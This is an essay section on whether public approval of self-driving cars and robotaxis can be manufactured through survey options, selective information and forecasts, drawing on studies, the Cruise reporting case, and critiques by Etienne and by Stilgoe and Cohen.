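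Age is the hardest case, because people disagree about whether the screen should include it. Paulo and Kirchmair use human rights to exclude it from public decision, while Savulescu and colleagues leave it open to deliberation. A vote cannot fairly settle this disagreement. If a mostly young country voted on whether old people had a right to equal protection from cars, the young would be deciding how far to limit their own power over the old.

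## Whether a public consensus can be manufactured

A consensus is manufactured when the people who gain from it bring it about by controlling the options, the information or the framing. For example, a vote on whether self-driving cars may consider people's ages would be worth even less if a carmaker had written the question and supplied the facts. Walter Lippmann, who thought the public's proper job was to check power, wrote about "the manufacture of consent" as early as 1922.

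Interested parties can also persuade people honestly. Suppose three residents of a city move from opposing robotaxis to supporting them. One reads the operator's crash records alongside a critic's analysis and finds the records convincing. Another crosses in front of the cars every day for a year and finds that they always stop. The third is told in an advertisement that the cars crash less than people do, but not that the comparison includes drivers on icy roads, where the cars never go. All three would give the same answer in a poll, and the operator profits from each change of mind, but only the third resident would have reason to feel cheated on learning how their mind was changed.

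If the cars in the advertisement really are safer, the third resident's belief is true, and the city may do well to permit the cars. But the approval adds nothing to the case for them, because the same advertisement could have won approval for a dangerous car. Opponents can also manufacture a consensus, for instance by publicising every robotaxi crash while never mentioning crashes by their own taxis, as a taxi firm might.

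### Fixing the options

The people who write a survey choose which answers it allows. The Moral Machine made people choose whom to spare, which made support for favouring the young look stronger than it does when people can choose equal treatment. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* reports a 2021 experiment in which 406 people judged whether a car should swerve to spare pedestrians, with the option of saying they had no preference. They chose that option in 18.9% of their answers. Giving people only 15 seconds to decide raised the share of answers in favour of swerving from about 61% to 64%, a barely statistically significant difference.

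Surveys about crash dilemmas also tend to leave out options that would prevent the dilemma. The car that could not stop for a fallen cyclist 8 metres ahead was travelling at 50 km/h. At 30 km/h, the same brakes, applied instantly, would have stopped it in about 4.3 metres, so there would have been no dilemma. Visitors to the Moral Machine could not answer "drive more slowly" or "keep these cars off this street". Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* argues more broadly that the trolley problem distracts people from how the cars work and from the real ethical issues in bringing them to cities.

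A manufacturer would gain from this omission because arguing about whom a car should hit distracts people from its speed. But academics designed the Moral Machine, and it isn't obvious what they would gain from any particular answer. Narrow options produce a manufactured consensus only if someone who profits from them sets them or knowingly relies on them. A company would be knowingly relying on them if it cited the website's results to defend its fast cars.

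Dumouchel (2019), in *Philosophy and the Politics of Moral Machines*, is less charitable and calls the experiment essentially "a market survey concerning the social acceptance of a dangerous technology". That seems too harsh. A market survey would have asked people what they wanted to buy, and the website did not. Three of its designers had asked that in earlier surveys and found that people were reluctant to buy the car they thought most moral, which was not good publicity for the industry.

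### Selecting the information

People who know little about self-driving cars depend on other people's descriptions of the cars. After the dilemmas, the 406 participants in *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* read six descriptions of self-driving cars, all based on real data, and rated on a five-point scale how likely they would be to use each car. The table gives the average ratings, converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

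| What the descriptions covered | First description | Second description |
|---|---|---|
| Technical capabilities (neutral) | 0.489 | 0.618 |
| Crashes (negative) | 0.378 | 0.475 |
| Benefits, and crashes compared with human drivers' (positive) | 0.680 | 0.692 |

The average rating rose from about 0.43 for the negative descriptions to 0.69 for the positive ones, or roughly one point on the original scale. The experiment can't show that tone caused this large shift, because everyone read the descriptions in the same order, with the positive ones last. Ratings of the two neutral descriptions also differed by 0.13, about the same as the drop from the neutral average to the negative one, so the particular facts seem to have mattered as well as whether they were good or bad news.

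The positive descriptions also compared the cars with human drivers. People need that comparison to help them judge which is more dangerous, because they can't judge this from a list of crashes alone. The highest ratings may therefore have come from the best-informed people. An honest company would want people to see the comparison, but so would a dishonest one if it was favourable.

Framing may also change how people weigh risks against benefits. *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) studied this for people working alongside robots. After a negative presentation, a perceived benefit counted for less among people who saw more risk. If the reported effects are in standard deviations, one extra unit of benefit raised the robots' perceived value by about 0.63 for people who saw an average risk, but by only 0.31 for those who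 saw a risk one unit higher. After a positive presentation, people added risks and benefits together, so a benefit counted the same however much risk they saw. If the same is true of cars, a company whose reassuring message arrives first gains some favourable answers and also keeps perceived risk from reducing the weight people give to benefits.

But tone does not always change attitudes. *Effect of autonomous vehicle-related eWOM on (fe)males’ attitude and perceived risk* describes an online experiment in which people read positive, negative or mixed comments about self-driving cars. Attitudes did not differ between the groups, but those who read mixed comments saw the most risk. This gives companies an incentive to avoid presenting good and bad together, even though an honest account would usually include both.

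Some of the advice companies receive is also misguided. Othman (2021), in *Public acceptance and perception of autonomous vehicles*, told manufacturers to "emphasize the safety of AVs and prove to the public" that using one is not risky. Yet the same review cites a 2020 analysis in which self-driving cars were much more likely than human drivers to have accidents. That analysis probably overstated the danger, because it counted every failure that made the software hand control back to a person as an accident. Even so, companies could not honestly promise to prove that their cars were safe before knowing whether this was true.

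Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, did much worse. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 6 metres while pulling over. Cruise left the dragging out of a report to federal regulators. In November 2024 the US Department of Justice announced that the company had admitted submitting a false report to influence an investigation. Residents who judged the cars by Cruise's report to regulators would not have known that the car dragged the pedestrian.

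However, companies do not control most of what people read. *An acceptance divergence?* compared news articles, a Eurobarometer survey and policy documents in the European Union. The news was mostly negative and most citizens were wary, while the policy documents were largely positive. Jelinski, Etzrodt and Engesser found a slight positive bias and a lack of detail in five leading German newspapers. Neither result suggests that the industry controls the press. The lack of detail may matter more than the bias, since readers with few facts are probably easier to sway.

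### Treating approval as already given

At a technology conference in October 2025, a journalist asked Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, whether society would accept a death "potentially caused by a robot" if a Waymo were involved in a fatal crash but self-driving cars had reduced road deaths overall. "I think that society will," she replied, according to The Independent's *Waymo co-CEO says society will accept a death*. She added that people at the company talk about when, not whether, such a crash will happen, and that they plan for it.

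Her prediction that the public would accept the death may well be right, but it doesn't settle whether the death would be morally acceptable, which would depend on how it happened and who had been bearing the risk. She also said that society should hold companies to a high standard of safety, and that companies that hide their records are not earning the right to make the roads safer.

A forecast of public approval can help bring it about. Saravanos (2026), in *Global drivers and barriers to the public acceptance of autonomous vehicles*, analysed a survey from 17 countries and found that social influence was one of the three main factors behind people's intention to use level 3 cars, which still need a driver ready to take over. Such a survey can't show whether the influence came before the intention. But in the experiment that Blumenthal describes, telling computer scientists that their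 peers would let a car sacrifice them changed their choices. In a survey that Othman cites, 87% of respondents said they would wait for early adopters' opinions before getting a self-driving car.

Suppose that 30% of a city's residents firmly support robotaxis, 20% firmly oppose them, and the other half adopt whatever view they believe most people hold. If the operator announces that most residents approve, and people believe it, approval rises to 80%. If a newspaper instead announces that most residents disapprove, and people believe that, disapproval rises to 70%. Either announcement becomes true once people believe it, so an accurate poll taken afterwards would not show that the consensus was manufactured.

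Ridership figures can mislead in a similar way. Waymo completed a million and a half driverless rides in California in a month, which shows that many customers are willing to ride in the cars. A company that cited this figure as proof that Californians accept the cars would be leaving out pedestrians and others who share the road.

Governments can create the same impression through law. In *The leitmotif of AI safety*, Jambort, Rakotovahiny and Teresi describe how French authorities quickly presented self-driving cars as an economic opportunity and then built a legal framework for them. They quote another scholar's view that giving artificial intelligence a legal status is "likely to reduce distrust of it". A law passed mainly to reassure people might lead them to trust self-driving cars as much as if the cars had passed a demanding official test, but with much less reason.

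### Etienne's accusation

The French philosopher Hubert Etienne thinks that both the Moral Machine and the industry's talk of saving lives misuse ethics. Rigley (2022), in *When AI Ethics Goes Astray*, summarises his paper of the same name. His case against using the survey's results runs roughly as follows:

1. The Moral Machine's visitors were disproportionately tech-savvy, and nothing ensured that their answers matched what they really thought was right.
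2. They gave first reactions and did not reason about the cases or debate them.
3. Adding up such reactions does not produce shared moral knowledge.
4. The results therefore can't justify programming a car to decide who dies.

John Harris had made much the same complaint about unconsidered preferences, but Etienne goes further and treats the whole method as a political threat. According to the University of Oxford's abstract for his talk *When AI Ethics Goes Astray*, theories of "computational social choice", which combine people's preferences by algorithm, are a great danger to democracies. Rigley's summary suggests he might think so because people facing a moral question reason, argue and form their own opinions, which a system that only counts their reactions leaves out.

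The crucial third step is Etienne's claim that "aggregating individual uninformed beliefs does not produce any common reasoned knowledge". As a general claim about aggregation, this is too strong. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority can be far more reliable than its members. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time.

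But a manufactured consensus breaks the theorem's conditions. If each person has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 2% of the time. If all 101 have relied on the same misleading advertisement, their mistakes are not independent, and the majority may be hardly more reliable than one person. The theorem also assumes that the question has a correct answer, which is controversial in ethics. And a majority that happens to be right may still have no reasons to give the family of someone the car has killed. Etienne is therefore right that the result is not reasoned knowledge. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* makes the related objection that testing software against the survey's results uses survey data as a stand-in for moral facts.

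Etienne also argues that cars should not make ethical decisions at all, because they are not moral agents and nobody would be clearly responsible for the outcome. This is less convincing, because the people who choose, approve and sell the software are moral agents, and the law can hold them responsible. His alternative is to leave ethical decisions to human drivers, which is impossible in a robotaxi without a driver.

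In the second half of his case, he makes the accusation of manufacture, arguing that using moral considerations as leverage to win favourable regulation "has no solid foundations". In a short statement in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), he complains of a "clear lack of neutrality" among many academics and industry experts who write about self-driving cars, and says that people use the language of ethics to avoid regulation and distract the public from the real issues. In *What's wrong with AI ethics narratives*, Tafani makes a similar charge against technology companies in general, arguing that they escape democratic control by turning political questions into technical ones.

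Neither statement documents a particular case of lobbying, but a lobbyist could easily gain leverage from the estimate that Menon and Alexander cite, of 500,000 deaths prevented over fifty years. That averages about 830 a month, so the lobbyist could tell a legislature that 830 people die for every month it spends debating a safety rule. The estimate doesn't support that claim, because it concerns widespread use over decades, and a month's delay to one company's permit would have a much smaller effect. An accurate estimate of that effect would still be a good argument for deciding quickly.

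### Would the cars save more people, or only different ones?

Etienne offers three arguments against the claim that self-driving cars are good because they prevent drivers' errors. The strangest is that the cars would not save more people, only different people, because their victims would not be the ones who die under human driving. Suppose human drivers would kill 100 people in a city and self-driving cars would kill 20, of whom 15 would otherwise have lived. The cars save 95 of the 100 and kill 15 others, so 80 fewer people die, even though most of the victims are different people.

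According to Rigley, Etienne relies here on Derek Parfit's non-identity problem, which concerns choices that affect who will ever exist. If a policy leads to different people being born, it is hard to say that it harmed those who would not have existed without it. But most people who might die on the road next year already exist, so the problem mostly doesn't arise. The argument is a reminder that a lower death toll can hide a shift of risk, here onto the 15, but it doesn't show that the cars save nobody.

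He also argues that the money spent on developing the cars could have relieved starvation. That is true of most spending, including on ordinary cars, and investors who gave up on robotaxis would probably look for another profitable business before they funded famine relief. Finally, he argues that if the cars' decisions undermine ethical principles or the value of individuals, they wrong huge numbers of people every day, even people who never encounter the cars. Whether they do depends on the rules the cars follow. It would be hard to argue that a rule to brake without considering anyone's age or status undermines the value of individuals.

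Rigley also finds this half of the paper less compelling. Its failures do not remove the grounds for Etienne's suspicion about the industry's motives, though, because companies gain from lenient rules and choose which moral considerations to publicise.

### Public dialogues

The UK government consulted people at greater length. Stilgoe, in *A public consultation on self-driving cars has raised important and challenging questions*, calls the exercise the world's first large-scale, in-depth public dialogue on connected and autonomous vehicles. According to the appendices to *CAV public acceptability dialogue*, participants completed a survey and then attended an introductory evening. They later spent a full day experiencing the technology and discussing the "boundaries of acceptability", followed by a half-day workshop on "barriers and solutions".

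This design avoids several faults of a quick survey. People had time to think and could hear one another's reasons, and the organisers wanted to know what language participants already used for the technology. But the word "barriers" implies a goal being obstructed, which here seems to have been wider use of the cars. Participants could say where the limits should be, but in the final session the organisers apparently invited them to help overcome the obstacles.

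Stilgoe and Cohen (2021), in *Rejecting acceptance*, say that much public engagement assumes awareness leads to acceptance and acceptance leads to adoption. They object that this treats the public as users rather than citizens. As citizens, people can ask for different streets, a different product or no product at all, instead of only choosing whether to use the one on offer. If acceptance is the goal, organisers will tend to assume that people who refuse the technology haven't had it explained well enough, and will respond by explaining it further.

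The chain is also doubtful as a prediction. Othman compares surveys from 2014, in which average acceptance in different countries ranged from 3.6 to 4.3 out of 5, with one from 2017, in which it was 3.3. People had presumably heard more about the cars by then, including news of a fatal crash. The surveys covered different samples, so they are weak evidence of a decline, but they don't suggest that awareness reliably leads to acceptance.

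When people can answer in their own words, they do more than accept or reject the industry's plans. *Public anticipations of self-driving vehicles in the UK and US* analysed written answers from 4,860 people in the UK and 1,890 in the US about what the cars brought to mind and why anyone should or should not develop them. Respondents hoped for safer roads, but wrote more often about safety concerns. Many also imagined a relationship between the technology, other road users and the future that differed from the one developers assume. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, mentions pedestrians who stressed equity and wanted the technology in public transport, an answer that a survey about whom a car should hit could not have produced.

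Stilgoe and Cohen are right to reject acceptance as the aim of a dialogue, but a city still has to decide whether to issue a permit. A dialogue that could not lead to a refusal would be closer to advertising. The city can count the conditions people set as a result of the dialogue, and refuse the permit until the cars meet them.

### The case for familiarity and data

Companies can reply that most people change their minds for good reasons. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* reports that earlier experience with self-driving features is associated with greater acceptance. This is partly because people who already like the technology are more likely to try it, but experience is also a fair way to correct an unfounded fear. For example, a pedestrian who stops fearing the cars after seeing them yield every morning has not been manipulated.

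People learn little about rare events from experience. Suppose a self-driving car injures a pedestrian once in every million encounters. Someone who crosses in front of such cars five times a day has about 1,800 encounters in a year, and a 99.8% chance of not being hurt. If the cars were ten times as dangerous, the chance would still be about 98%. Nearly everyone would get through the year unhurt either way, so they couldn't tell from familiarity alone how dangerous the cars are.

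According to Futurism, Waymo's figures show 91% fewer crashes than human-driven vehicles have. Mawakana points out that the company records its crashes in a public database, and wants other companies to do the same. The database is a substantial answer to the charge of selecting information, because critics can examine the records and publish their own conclusions. But the 91% figure doesn't show how the remaining harm is divided among passengers, cyclists and pedestrians.

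The industry also has a reasonable complaint about the press, because news coverage can make a rare danger seem common. Othman quotes Elon Musk, who found it disturbing that journalists covered crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot so heavily when about 1.2 million people a year die in crashes without it. But Musk's comparison is also misleading, because it sets a small fleet against all the world's traffic. A fleet that drove a millionth of the world's kilometres and was exactly as dangerous as ordinary traffic would kill only about one person a year. A fair comparison needs rates per kilometre for similar roads and conditions, which neither alarming headlines nor Musk's total provides.

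Some support for self-driving cars may come from people's own experience of bad driving and owe little to companies' publicity. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) suggests that dissatisfaction with human drivers makes people more open to alternatives. It cites a 2024 Pew Research Center survey in which 49% of Americans said that people in their community were driving less safely than five years earlier, and 78% called drivers' use of mobile phones a major local problem.

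Trust is harder to assess, because people can trust a company for good or bad reasons. In Washington State University's *Trust, more than knowledge, critical for acceptance of fully autonomous vehicles* (2024), Robinson-Tay, one of the researchers, says promoters should communicate the risks as well as the benefits so that people have a balanced understanding of what they are buying. This is a better conclusion than the one a company might be tempted to draw, that it should work on its image and neglect its explanations.

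### Three questions to ask of an agreement

The difference between persuasion and manufacture suggests a test with three parts:

1. Would people still agree if they knew the important facts that the promoter knows?
2. Do they have a real option to refuse?
3. Would they give the same answer if someone with nothing to gain had written the question?

The important facts would include crash rates for each kind of road user, the conditions in which the cars don't operate, known faults, and any rule that favours passengers. For pedestrians, a real option to refuse means their community can withhold or withdraw a permit. The table applies the test to several agreements that people might claim exist.

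| Claimed agreement | Full disclosure | Option to refuse | Disinterested question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars should save the larger group | Probably survives as a moral view, less clearly as a law | The surveys bound nobody | Survives; separate research teams found it |
| Cars should save the young | Doubtful once people learn that software may misjudge age | The surveys bound nobody | Fails; support depends on the wording |
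| Riders accept robotaxis | Depends on what they know about the cars' record | Yes, if they have another way to travel | Buying a ride answers no question about rules |
| Society will accept a robotaxi death | Depends on the crash and the record | Only if regulators can stop the service | Unknown; the forecast came from the company |

An agreement can fail the test without being wrong. People might approve of today's robotaxis even more if they had all the facts instead of a company's exaggerations. But until someone gives them the facts and asks them, the company cannot use their approval to justify the rule.

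Disinterest is the hardest condition to meet. Governments want the jobs, researchers want attention, and Etienne was working for Facebook when he complained that experts were not neutral. Letting opponents write the questions may be more practical. A robotaxi company and a pedestrians' association could each draft a survey and add the facts it thought the other had left out. If residents gave the same answer to both versions, neither side could easily claim that the other had manufactured it. If the answers differed, the city would at least know which facts or phrases had made the difference.

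A city could apply this test to Mawakana's forecast before a fatal crash. It would publish the cars' safety record separately for passengers, cyclists and pedestrians, and ask residents what rate of serious injury they would tolerate and what kind of failure should suspend the service. It would then write their answers into the permit. After a death, the regulator could check whether the company had kept to those conditions instead of guessing from headlines whether society had accepted the death.
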